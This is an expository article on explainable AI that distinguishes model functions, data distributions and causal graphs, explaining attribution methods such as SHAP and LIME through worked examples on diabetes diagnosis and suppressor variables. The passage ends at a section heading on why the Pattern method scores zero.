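# Distinct explanation problems in explainable AI, and why useful explanations need the data distribution and causal structure

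## What are a model function, a data distribution and a causal graph?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that develops methods for making the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. Its most common product is a feature attribution, which gives each input of a model a score that users read as the importance of that input. Engineers use these scores to find faults in a model, scientists use them to find patterns in nature, and people who have received an unwelcome decision use them to find out what they could change.

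Researchers disagree about what an explanation needs to draw on. Most methods use only the trained model and perhaps some data to run through it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that this is too little for the purposes people usually have in mind. Karimi (2026) goes further in *Position*, arguing that complete answers to the field's questions require a causal model of the system. The dispute is hard to follow without distinguishing three things that people conflate when they talk about "what the model uses": the function that training produced, the distribution of the data, and the causes that produce the data.

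### A patient who ate breakfast

A medical example in *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) contains all three. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose, G, to find out whether the patient has diabetes. The patient should have fasted but had breakfast, so the doctor also notes the carbohydrate intake, C. G and C are the features, or input variables, of the model. The doctor wants to know the target, Y, which is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not.

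Supervised learning starts with records of past cases for which both the features and the target are known. An algorithm adjusts the parameters of a function f to bring f(C, G) as close as possible to Y on those records, in the hope that it will also be close for new patients. The resulting f is the model function. It takes two numbers and returns one, called the model's output. Even an excellent model's output is distinct from the target, because the output is a number calculated by a computer and the target is a condition of the patient's body.

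The data distribution is the joint probability distribution of C, G and Y, that is, how often each combination of values occurs in the population that supplied the records. In the example 15 percent of patients have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake follows a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, the same for patients with and without diabetes. Glucose follows

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

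where U is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. (The numbers are invented, but they look sensible if one reads C in grams and G in milligrams per decilitre.)

The distribution settles what the best possible model function is. If training penalises squared error, or the cross-entropy loss that is usual for yes-or-no targets, the optimum is the conditional expectation of the target given the features, which here is simply the probability of diabetes given C and G. Bayes' rule gives

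$$f(C,G) \approx \sigma\big(0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109.3)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function subtracts the part of the glucose reading that breakfast accounts for and compares the remainder with a threshold. For a patient with a glucose value of 125, the output is about 0.03 if breakfast was 60 and about 0.96 if it was 20.

### Association and the causal graph

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, and associated otherwise. Carbohydrate intake and diabetes are independent in this population because 15 percent of patients have diabetes whether they eat a heavy or a light breakfast. Glucose and diabetes are strongly associated. Among patients with a glucose reading of 150, about 92 percent have diabetes. Association has no direction, so glucose and diabetes could be associated because diabetes raises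 glucose, because glucose causes diabetes, or because something else causes both.

A causal graph shows the direction of causation, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) stress in *Causal Inference* that omitting an arrow also makes a claim, that there is no direct effect. The graph of the breakfast example is C → G ← Y, so diabetes is a cause of one of the features, and the model works backwards from an effect to its cause.

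Larger graphs are built up from three patterns, which differ in how association travels along them.

In a chain, one variable influences another through a third. For example, breakfast affects glucose, which affects the printed lab result. Breakfast and the printed result are therefore associated, but for someone who already knows the true glucose value, knowing about breakfast doesn't help predict the printed result.

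A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them associated even if neither influences the other. In Wang and colleagues' example of a job-training programme, motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work regardless of whether they enrol. Participants would therefore find work more often than non-participants even if the programme had no effect. Among equally motivated people, the association due to motivation disappears.

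A collider is a variable with two causes. Learning its value has the opposite effect, since it can make independent causes dependent. For example, when two dice are rolled out of sight, knowing the first result doesn't help someone predict the second. But if they also know that the dice add up to seven, a two on the first means the second is a five.

Glucose is a collider in the breakfast example. If the reading is 125, a large breakfast is enough to explain it, so diabetes is unlikely. If the breakfast was small, diabetes is the probable cause. The output is therefore 0.03 in the first case and 0.96 in the second, even though breakfast alone carries no information about diabetes. Such a feature is called a suppressor.

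How a data set is collected can also unintentionally fix the value of a collider. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives an example in which ear infections and throat infections occur independently but are associated among visitors to an ear, nose and throat clinic, because a visitor whose ears are fine is more likely to have come about their throat.

The causal graph contains information that the data distribution lacks. Wang and colleagues point out that a chain A → B → C and a common cause A ← B → C imply the same independences, so knowing the independences isn't enough to distinguish the two graphs.

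### Equations, and what it means to intervene

A graph shows which variables influence which, but not how strongly or in what form. A structural causal model, or SCM, fills this in. It consists of the variables, one equation for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term, and the probability distribution of the noise. For the breakfast example:

$$C = U_C, \qquad Y = U_Y, \qquad G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U_G.$$

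Drawing the three noise terms and then evaluating the equations in the order of the arrows produces one patient. Martin and Haufe, like many authors, assume that the noise terms are independent, which amounts to assuming that the graph includes every common cause of its variables.

An SCM differs from an ordinary statistical model in having a rule for interventions. Setting a variable to a value from outside means replacing its equation with that value and leaving the other equations unchanged. Setting G to 150 is written do(G = 150), a notation that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the graph, this operation removes every arrow that points into G.

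Suppose, then, that a drip raises everyone's glucose to 150. The equation for Y is untouched, so the share of diabetics stays at 15 percent:

$$P(Y=1 \mid G=150) \approx 0.92, \qquad P(Y=1 \mid do(G=150)) = 0.15.$$

The rule assumes that the intervention leaves the other equations unchanged. Wang and colleagues warn that this assumption sometimes fails, for example when a patient who knows about a treatment also changes other habits.

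One can sometimes work out the effect of an intervention from passive observation. If L stands for measured variables that include every common cause of a treatment A and an outcome Y, and none that A itself affects, then

$$P(Y \mid do(A=a)) = \sum_{l} P(L=l)\,P(Y \mid A=a, L=l),$$

provided that people with every value of L sometimes receive the treatment and sometimes do not. In the job-training case this means comparing participants and non-participants of equal motivation and education, and then averaging the comparisons over the whole population. The formula needs the graph as well as the data, because it is the graph that shows which variables belong in L.

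### Three levels of question

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates all three with one invented drug. In the example, a quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. Only resistant people develop a certain symptom, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people with that symptom. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the others.

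Questions of association concern what one sees. Of the patients who took the drug, 74 percent survived; of those who did not, 32 percent.

Questions of intervention concern what would happen if someone acted. If everybody took the drug, only the resistant 25 percent would survive, whereas 40 percent would survive if nobody took it. The drug therefore does harm on average. It looks beneficial only because resistance is a confounder, which leads to a prescription through the symptom and also leads to survival.

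Counterfactual questions are about how a case with a known outcome would have turned out under different conditions. In the model, for example, about 2 percent of the patients who died without taking the drug would have lived if they had taken it. No experiment could measure that figure directly, because nobody can treat the same patient again from the start.

Wang and colleagues use a coin flip to show how an intervention differs from a counterfactual. Someone offers you 10,000 dollars for correctly predicting the flip, and you say heads and lose. Saying heads and saying tails have the same expected payoff, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But given that the coin landed tails, saying tails would have made you 10,000 dollars richer.

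### Changing the input and changing the world

The word "intervention" is also ambiguous in machine learning, because it can mean a change to the model's input or a change in the world. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish an object's true features from the numbers someone feeds into the algorithm, which normally match them but need not. Changing one of those numbers leaves the other inputs and the world as they are, whereas changing the real variable also changes everything it causes.

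The model outputs 0.03 for the patient with a breakfast carbohydrate value of 60 and a glucose value of 125. If we change the carbohydrate value to 20 and keep glucose at 125, the output rises to 0.96.

We can instead ask what would have happened if the patient had really eaten 20. This is a counterfactual question, and we can answer it with the SCM in three steps. First, we infer what the observations imply about this patient. The constant accounts for 85 of the glucose reading of 125 and breakfast for 24, leaving 16 for diabetes and noise together. Second, we replace the equation for C with the value 20. Third, we recompute glucose with the same remainder of 16, which gives 85 + 8 + 16 = 109. The model returns 0.03 for inputs of 20 and 109, as before. The patient's diabetes status is also unchanged, since no arrow leads from breakfast to diabetes.

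Computing the effect of changing an input does not require knowing how the real variables influence each other. As Janzing and colleagues observe, it is enough that the inputs cause the output. The second calculation used the equation for glucose.

### What the common methods compute

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the same patient, it is about 0.013 per unit of glucose and −0.005 per unit of carbohydrate. In image models, a picture of the gradients for all pixels is called a saliency map. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one feature among the cases in a data set and measures how much the model's performance drops. LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs near one input and reports its coefficients. A counterfactual explanation is a smallest change to the model's input that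 produces a different output. If only glucose may vary and the cut-off is 0.5, the patient's value has to rise from 125 to about 134. Despite the name, the definition of a counterfactual explanation does not use an SCM.

Shapley values need a little more explanation. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In XAI the players are the features. One first chooses a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the set F of all n features. The score of feature j is then

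$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in v when feature j is added to the features in S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j when all features are put in random order. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its average contribution over all orderings, and the Shapley values of all features add up to v(F) − v(∅).

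Everything else depends on v. It can be the share of variance that a regression explains with the features in S, or the best prediction of the target from those features. In the widely used software package SHAP, v is the trained model's expected output when only the features in S are known. Computing it requires choosing how to average over the other features. The average can take into account their dependence on the known features (conditional expectation) or leave it out (marginal expectation).

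For the patient whose carbohydrate intake at breakfast was 60, let v(S) be the probability of diabetes given the features in S. This probability is 0.150 with no features, 0.150 with carbohydrate intake alone, 0.073 with glucose alone and 0.034 with both. The score for glucose is the average of 0.073 − 0.150 and 0.034 − 0.150, about −0.10. The score for carbohydrate intake is the average of 0 and 0.034 − 0.073, about −0.02. The two scores add up to 0.034 − 0.150, about −0.12.

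These scores are local, meaning they apply to one patient and would differ for another. Gradients and LIME coefficients are also local. A global score, such as permutation importance, is one number per feature for the whole model. Users often average the absolute values of local scores over many cases to get global ones, which discards the sign and any differences between patients.

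## What do people want explanations for?

Importance scores like those for the breakfast patient are a means to an end, and Haufe and colleagues sort the ends into three purposes.

One purpose is to diagnose and correct models and data. If an explanation shows a radiologist that a model based its cancer diagnosis on tissue she also finds suspicious, she will probably trust the diagnosis. If it highlights tissue unrelated to cancer, she may dismiss the model. LIME was intended for this use. In one example, it lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor then decides whether to believe the prediction.

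People also want explanations for scientific discovery. A disease may depend on an interaction between several genes that standard statistical tests miss. If a model has learned the interaction, an explanation could identify the genes, and researchers could test them in an experiment.

People also use explanations to find out what to change. For example, if a bank's model predicts that an applicant will not repay a loan, the explanation might recommend a higher salary. Haufe and colleagues point out that people usually expect such a change to affect the real outcome as well as the model's output. In intensive care, a medication that improved a patient's predicted survival but not their actual chances would be useless.

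### Three people and one score

Haufe and colleagues describe three people who want different things from an explanation. A regulator wants to know whether a protected attribute, such as sex or race, unduly affects a hiring model. A physician wants to make sure a clinical model does not rely on confounded features without biological relevance. A developer wants a list of the features the model uses, so she can remove the rest.

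A small invented example shows why one score per feature can't satisfy all of them. Suppose a firm predicts the job performance of applicants from a test score T and a variable A, which is 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for everyone else. Ability is the same on average in both age groups, a fifth of the applicants are over 50, and training has produced the function

$$f(T, A) = T + 5A.$$

Changing A from 0 to 1 adds 5 points to the output. With the marginal expectation, the Shapley value of A for an older applicant is 5 × (1 − 0.2) = 4.

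At least two situations could have led to this function, and the score for age is 4 in both. In one, the test has a time limit that lowers older applicants' test results by 5 points, and age has no bearing on performance. The extra 5 points then correct for the time limit, and both age groups receive the same predictions on average. In the other, the test is fair, but the performance ratings in the training data are 5 points higher for older staff than for younger staff of equal ability. Older applicants then receive predictions that are 5 points higher on average.

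The developer has her answer either way, because the model uses age and would predict worse without it. The regulator needs to know which situation is the real one, unless the law forbids any use of age, in which case the formula alone is enough. A question like the physician's is even harder to answer. Older staff may have higher ratings because their supervisors favour them or because experience makes them better at the job. The firm may also have recruited more selectively in the years when it hired most of them, which would make the year of hiring a confounder. Any of these causes could produce the same records of test scores, ages and ratings, so even perfect knowledge of their joint distribution would not show which one is right.

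Two uses of the same method can also conflict. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) gives the example of counterfactual explanations. Someone who wants to know how to get a loan next time doesn't need to know that being younger would have helped, so age should not appear in the explanation. But someone who wants to contest the decision may need that information, since it could be evidence of discrimination.

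### Trust and the law

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners what they had wanted from explanations in a recent project. Respondents could name several goals. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, twenty to increase trust and eighteen to debug a model. Only three mentioned compliance with regulations.

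Haufe and colleagues' list does not include trust, and there is a case for leaving it out. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, argue that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People may trust a system because of its record or its makers' reputation, and they may understand an explanation and remain unconvinced. Freiesleben and König add that an explanation should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model, rather than persuade them to trust it. If so, a method designed to raise trust has the wrong goal. A method could justify trust by answering some other question well, such as whether the model relies on something that will be absent in the hospital where it will be used.

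Compliance may soon matter to more people. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires providers to make the operation of high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

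This rule does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the product-safety laws in Annex I. The regulation gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

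Separately, people significantly and adversely affected by a decision that a system helped make can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The postponement does not mention this article, but it covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, on which the article depends.

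Neither provision specifies a quantity to compute. A deployer who has to use a hiring model appropriately might need any of the three answers in the example above, and a rejected applicant might want advice or grounds for a complaint. Someone still has to translate the legal wording into a specific question.

### Other ways to divide the field

Karimi divides explanations by whether they concern the data, the model or a decision, and gives two questions for each. People can ask what explains the data's distribution and which underlying factors generate the data. They can ask how the model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. They can also ask why the model made a decision and why it would have decided differently for another input. For example, "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about data, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" is one about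 a decision. Karimi matches the three pairs of questions to Pearl's levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals.

The match between questions and levels is only rough. Asking which factors generate the data is already a causal question, although Karimi places it on the level of association. For questions about the model, the relevant causal system is the computation itself, with the network's layers as its variables, so anyone who has the network has the full causal model. The causal model of the applicants, their careers and their employers is separate and much harder to get. The last question is also ambiguous, because it could be about changing the input or changing the world.

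*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler division, between model audit and scientific inference. An auditor checks the model against facts or norms they already have, while a scientist hopes to learn unknown facts from the model. An auditor may want to know how the model treats impossible combinations of features, but a scientist would learn nothing about nature from this. Scientists still need audits, because they should not learn from a model until it has gone through several rounds of checking and improvement.

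This seems to contradict Haufe and colleagues, who hold that diagnosis also requires information about how the data was generated. The hiring example suggests that the disagreement is mostly about wording. An auditor can find the 5 points for age without any data, because they are a property of the function. Whether they are a fault depends on the test and the ratings, which the auditor has to know about from other sources.

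Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, classifies explanations by where they would let someone intervene. Diagnostic explanations identify what in a trained model led to a particular output, and expectation explanations describe how a type of model behaves in general. Explication makes an output understandable to a particular person. Role explanations justify using the model in its social setting, for instance by showing who reviews its decisions. Yao puts saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values in the diagnostic group and compares them to the flight recorder of a crashed aircraft. Investigators need the recording, but the cause may lie in maintenance or operating procedures, which the recorder doesn't cover.

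Renftle and colleagues are more sceptical about what algorithms can contribute. They imagine a user, Alice, whose spam filter has just flagged an email. She might ask why the filter classified this email as spam, how it works, why it disagrees with her, or what distinguishes spam from normal email. They list seven such questions and argue that current algorithms can help only with those that reduce to the question of how to represent the model as a simple function of interpretable attributes.

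All of these authors agree that "explanation" covers several tasks and that a good result for one may be useless for another, but they disagree about what unites the tasks. Karimi argues that the answers all follow from the true causal model, and he offers a proof that complete answers to all six questions require it. Yao denies that any one kind of explanation can replace the others. Yao's position is stronger, at least for the social kinds, because even a perfect causal model of hiring would not settle whether an applicant can follow the explanation or whether a firm ought to use the model at all. For questions with numerical answers, the disagreement is about how much of the causal model each one needs.

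### Methods before problems

Haufe and colleagues' main criticism is that the field builds algorithms first and looks for uses afterwards. They observe that the inventors of LIME never defined which features it should highlight. Whatever LIME highlights therefore counts as important by definition, and nobody can show that it is wrong. Similarly, Freiesleben and König say that the typical paper opens with the need for trust or transparency, presents a formalism and some attractive images, and ends by showing that the new method performs best on a benchmark its inventors designed.

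To measure this habit, Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and had a language model answer 20 questions about each. By this count, 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method, and 11 percent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them. The 11 percent figure is only a rough guide, because an error rate of about 12 percent is as large as the figure. Errors at that rate are too small to explain why so many papers were counted as proposing new methods.

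This criticism applies only partly to LIME, which minimises the error of a simple model near the input. But Moshkovitz and colleagues note that the size of the neighbourhood is a setting without a stated meaning, so a user who gets different explanations from two settings can't tell which to prefer. They name counterfactual explanations as an exception to the criticism, because these have a precise objective and anyone can check whether a method has met it.

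Defenders of other methods can reply that axioms also define a problem. Haufe and colleagues cite the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues. It requires a non-zero score for a feature if an input and a reference input (the baseline) differ only in that feature and the model's outputs for them differ. It also requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. Completeness, as usually defined for attributions, requires the scores to add up to the difference between the two outputs. Together, such axioms define the task of dividing a difference in output fairly among the features. They can also determine the answer, since Shapley proved that a short list of axioms allows only one formula once the value function is fixed.

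Haufe and colleagues accept such axioms as sensible checks but deny that they define a correct or useful explanation. For the breakfast patient, the baseline could be the same patient with a breakfast value of 20 instead of 60, which raised the output from 0.03 to 0.96. Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for breakfast because the two inputs differ only in that feature. Completeness requires the scores to add up to about −0.9, and the usual methods assign all of this to breakfast because glucose is the same in both inputs. Yet breakfast and diabetes are independent in this population, so a doctor who reads this score, which the axioms require, as a sign that breakfast is related to diabetes will be wrong.

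So the reply answers the claim that these methods solve no stated problem, but it doesn't justify how people use them, because the stated problem concerns the function and most of the purposes above concern the world. Freiesleben and König come close to this position when they insist that explanation methods aren't wrong, since each correctly describes a formal aspect of the model. Readers make the mistake when they infer something further from that description. Even the word "completeness" can mislead them, because Moshkovitz and colleagues use it in a different sense, to mean that an explanation covers enough for its intended use. A saliency map may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist had already found and still not help with the diagnosis.

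Deep learning advanced by building methods first, with theory following later. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that this does not justify the same approach in XAI, because deep learning had a clear signal of progress in that anyone could measure whether predictions improved. Their survey shows how weak the signal is in XAI. Of the 34 respondents, 26 said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, but 15 said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good.

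### What each question requires

Stating a question precisely also shows what one must know to answer it. Freiesleben and colleagues call a question identifiable if one can compute the answer from an optimal model together with some stated knowledge of the data distribution. In their example a researcher wants to know the average mathematics grade of students with a given grade in Portuguese. Her neural network m predicts the mathematics grade Y from many features X, of which the Portuguese grade P is only one. If the network is optimal for squared error, then

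$$E[Y \mid P] = E[\,m(X) \mid P\,].$$

She averages the network's outputs over students with that Portuguese grade, which requires knowing how the other features are distributed among them. The answer describes an association, and the equation does not determine whether better Portuguese would improve a student's mathematics.

The table applies the same reasoning to this section's questions. X_j is the feature each question is about, and the last column gives the least knowledge that seems sufficient to answer it. "Joint distribution" includes the target, unlike "feature distribution".

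| Question | Quantity sought | Least knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use this input? | Whether $f(x)$ changes when only $x_j$ changes | Function |
| Which small change to the input would flip this output? | The nearest input with a different output | Function |
| What simple rule does the model roughly follow? | The simple function with the smallest average difference from $f$ | Function and feature distribution |
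| Does the model favour one group on average? | $E[f(X) \mid A=1] - E[f(X) \mid A=0]$ | Function and feature distribution |
| Could a retrained model do without this feature? | The increase in the lowest achievable error without $X_j$ | Joint distribution |
| Does this feature carry information about the target? | Whether $P(Y \mid X_j)$ differs from $P(Y)$ | Joint distribution |
| Is the association entirely due to confounding? | Whether $X_j$ and $Y$ share a cause and neither influences the other | Causal graph |
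| Would changing this feature change the outcome on average? | $P(Y \mid do(X_j = x))$ | Causal graph and joint distribution |
| What would the model output if this person really changed? | $f$ at the inputs recomputed after the change | Function and full SCM |
| Would this person's real outcome have been different? | The counterfactual value of $Y$ for this person | Full SCM |

Where the table requires the joint distribution, an optimal model and the feature distribution can often replace it, as in the grades example. A randomised experiment can replace the causal graph for finding the average effect of a change. Without an experiment, the graph and the joint distribution suffice only if the data include enough of the common causes.

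When the rejected loan applicant asks what to change, the question could belong in the second row or any of the last three. The answer can differ widely depending on the row, as in the two calculations for the breakfast patient.

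## Why does a good model give weight to a feature that carries no information?

The diabetes model in the breakfast example needs the patient's carbohydrate intake, even though 15 percent of patients have diabetes regardless of how much carbohydrate they ate. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and they knew about suppressors long before research on explaining neural networks began.

According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), P. Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable can be uncorrelated with the target and still improve predictions of it, because it is correlated with other predictors. He named such variables suppressors because they suppress irrelevant variance in those predictors. In his best-known example, pilots' verbal ability had almost no correlation with their navigational skill, but adding it to a regression that already contained technical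 ability substantially improved the predictions, and verbal ability received a negative coefficient. Presumably a written test of technical ability partly measures how well someone reads, and the regression subtracts that part.

Later definitions were broader. In 1957, Lubin described variables that correlate positively with the target but have a negative coefficient. Conger's 1974 definition covers any variable whose inclusion in the regression increases another variable's regression weight.

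Kim (2019), in *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables*, used algorithms that infer causal graphs from independences and found that Horst's suppressors have the same structure as instrumental variables. An instrumental variable influences a treatment and is connected with the outcome only through that treatment. Psychologists recommend including suppressors in a regression, while specialists in causal inference recommend leaving instruments out. Kim explains that the advice differs because the regressions have different purposes. Including such a variable removes noise from a prediction, but it also removes the variation in the treatment that is free of confounding, which makes an estimate of the treatment's effect worse.

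### Brain scans and weight maps

The problem became pressing in neuroscience when researchers began training classifiers on brain recordings and reading the weights as maps of the brain. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place. In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so both weights are equally large and the map wrongly shows brain activity at the second channel.

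In another of their examples, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. The correlation between the class and the classifier's output is 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone. Weights can also be misleading about time as well as location. A classifier that detects the response to a stimulus may subtract the activity recorded before the stimulus, and someone who reads its weights could conclude that the brain responded in advance.

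In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) described the same situation with causal graphs. They call a brain feature relevant for encoding if it varies with the experimental condition, and relevant for decoding if it helps to identify the condition when all the other features are known. In the graph S → X₁ ← X₂, where S is a randomised stimulus, X₂ is relevant only for decoding. Others had called such features confounds, but Weichwald and colleagues prefer to say they provide "brain state context", and consider it an advantage of decoding models that they pick up these features. If one assumes there are no unmeasured common causes, finding a suppressor also shows that it influences one of the other features. They cite a study that used this reasoning to conclude that fast gamma oscillations influence a slower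 rhythm over the motor cortex.

Their graphs also show that a zero weight doesn't prove a feature is unrelated to the stimulus. In the chain S → X₁ → X₂, the stimulus S affects X₂, but X₂ adds no information about S once X₁ is known, so a good decoder can ignore it.

### Two features and one noise source

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduced the problem to two features, which makes it possible to calculate everything. The target Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and

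$$X_1 = Y + N_1, \qquad X_2 = N_2.$$

N₁ and N₂ are normally distributed noise terms with mean 0, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. X₂ is independent of Y, so a classifier that uses only X₂ does no better than guessing.

But X₂ contains information about the noise in X₁. The best prediction of N₁ from N₂ is (c s₁/s₂)N₂, and subtracting it from X₁ leaves

$$X_1 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}X_2 = Y + R, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(R) = s_1^2(1-c^2).$$

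R is the part of N₁ that X₂ can't predict. The optimal classifier chooses Y = 1 when this difference is positive. The textbook formula for two normally distributed classes leads to the same rule. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class means. The means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\-c\,s_1/s_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

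For s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the ratio c s₁/s₂ is about 1.01. Scaled to unit length, the weights are 0.70 for X₁ and −0.71 for X₂, so the weight of the uninformative feature is slightly larger in magnitude. Including X₂ with this weight reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288. Accuracy is 87 percent with X₁ alone, 50 percent with X₂ alone and 97 percent with both.

When X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1, neither feature alone favors either class. X₁ is exactly halfway between the class means, and X₂ alone leaves the classes equally likely whatever its value. But X₂ = 1 indicates noise of about 1.01 in X₁. Subtracting that noise from X₁ gives an estimate of about −1.01 for Y, so given both features, the probability that Y = −1 is 99.9 percent.

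The size of the effect depends on how strongly the noise is correlated. With c = 0.2 instead of 0.8, the weight of X₂ is only a quarter of the weight of X₁, and including X₂ raises accuracy by about half a percentage point.

### The same weights without a suppressor

Haufe and colleagues point out in their 2026 article that the same weights would mean something completely different if the features were independent. It is easy to construct such data. Keep X₁ as it was, but let

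$$X_2 = -0.63\,Y + N_2,$$

and make N₁ and N₂ independent, with the same variances as before. With independent noise, the weight of each feature is proportional to the effect of Y on it divided by its noise variance. That gives 1/0.8 = 1.25 for X₁ and −0.63/0.5 = −1.26 for X₂, which is the same ratio as before, and scaling to unit length again produces 0.70 and −0.71.

The classifier is identical, but X₂ now carries information about Y. X₂ achieves 81 percent accuracy on its own, and the two features together achieve 92 percent. The negative weight now means that high values of X₂ are evidence for Y = −1, whereas in the earlier data it subtracted the noise that X₂ measured.

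Nobody can tell these two situations apart by studying the function alone. Someone who knows that the classifier is optimal could tell them apart from a set of inputs, even without the targets, because the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is about 0.53 in the data with the suppressor and about −0.50 in the data with two informative features.

### A minimum requirement and eleven methods

Haufe and colleagues use the suppressor to formulate a test for explanation methods. A feature attribution method has the statistical association property (SAP) if a non-zero score for a feature always indicates that the feature is associated with the target:

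$$\text{non-zero score for } X_j \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \text{ and } Y \text{ are not independent.}$$

With real data, "non-zero" means significantly different from zero. The implication holds in only one direction, so a method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy the SAP but be useless. The property is therefore at most a minimum requirement.

Wilming and colleagues analysed several other methods. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiply each component by the change in that feature. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output when one feature is set to a given value in all cases and the other features keep their own values. An M-plot shows the average output among only the cases that have that value, and FIRM is the standard deviation of the M-plot's curve over the data. Pattern is the covariance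 between a feature and the model's output. Haufe and his co-authors proposed it in their neuroimaging paper as a replacement for weight maps.

The table gives the scores for the optimal classifier with unit-length weights. Local scores are for the case X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1. The last column shows the score of X₂ when the same classifier runs on the data with independent noise, where X₂ is informative.

| Method | X₁ | X₂ as suppressor | X₂ when informative |
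|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| LIME (up to a common factor) | 0.70 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Partial dependence (slope) | 0.70 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients (baseline 0, 0) | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, marginal expectation | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, conditional expectation | −0.36 | −0.36 | −1.01 |
| Nearest counterfactual (change in input) | 0.50 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
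| Permutation importance (squared error) | 1.91 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Pattern | 0.91 | 0 | −1.08 |
| M-plot | rising curve | flat line | falling curve |
| FIRM | 0.68 | 0 | 1.15 |

Only Pattern, M-plots and FIRM give the suppressor a score of zero. Six of the other methods give X₂ the same score whether it is a suppressor or an informative feature. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP attribute the whole output to X₂ in this case, because X₁ is at its average.

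Conditional SHAP takes the dependence between the features into account and still gives the suppressor half the credit. The expected output is 0 given either X₁ = 0 or X₂ = 1 alone, and −0.71 given both, so Shapley's formula divides the −0.71 equally between the two features.

Shapley values of explained variance depend on how one calculates the value function. Fitting a new linear regression for every subset of features gives the suppressor about 0.11 of a total of 0.78. Wilming and colleagues show that the suppressor's score is zero if one instead fits a single regression and sums each feature's weight times its correlation with the target.

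Three of their printed formulas need correcting, although the corrections don't change which methods score the suppressor. The nearest counterfactual is the closest point on the line where the output is zero. For weights of unit length this is

$$x^* = x - (w \cdot x)\,w,$$

which takes the case (0, 1) to (0.50, 0.49). The published formula gives (−0.50, 0.51), where the output is still −0.71. Integrated gradients for a linear function are simply w_j times the distance from the baseline, without the squares in the published version. And Pattern's first entry has to include the variance that Y itself contributes to X₁. With α = 0.70 as the weight of X₁,

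$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, f) = \alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y + N_1,\; Y + R) = \alpha\,\big(1 + s_1^2(1-c^2)\big) \approx 0.91.$$

Leaving out the 1 gives the published value, which would be 0.20 here.

### Why Pattern gives zero, and when it doesn't

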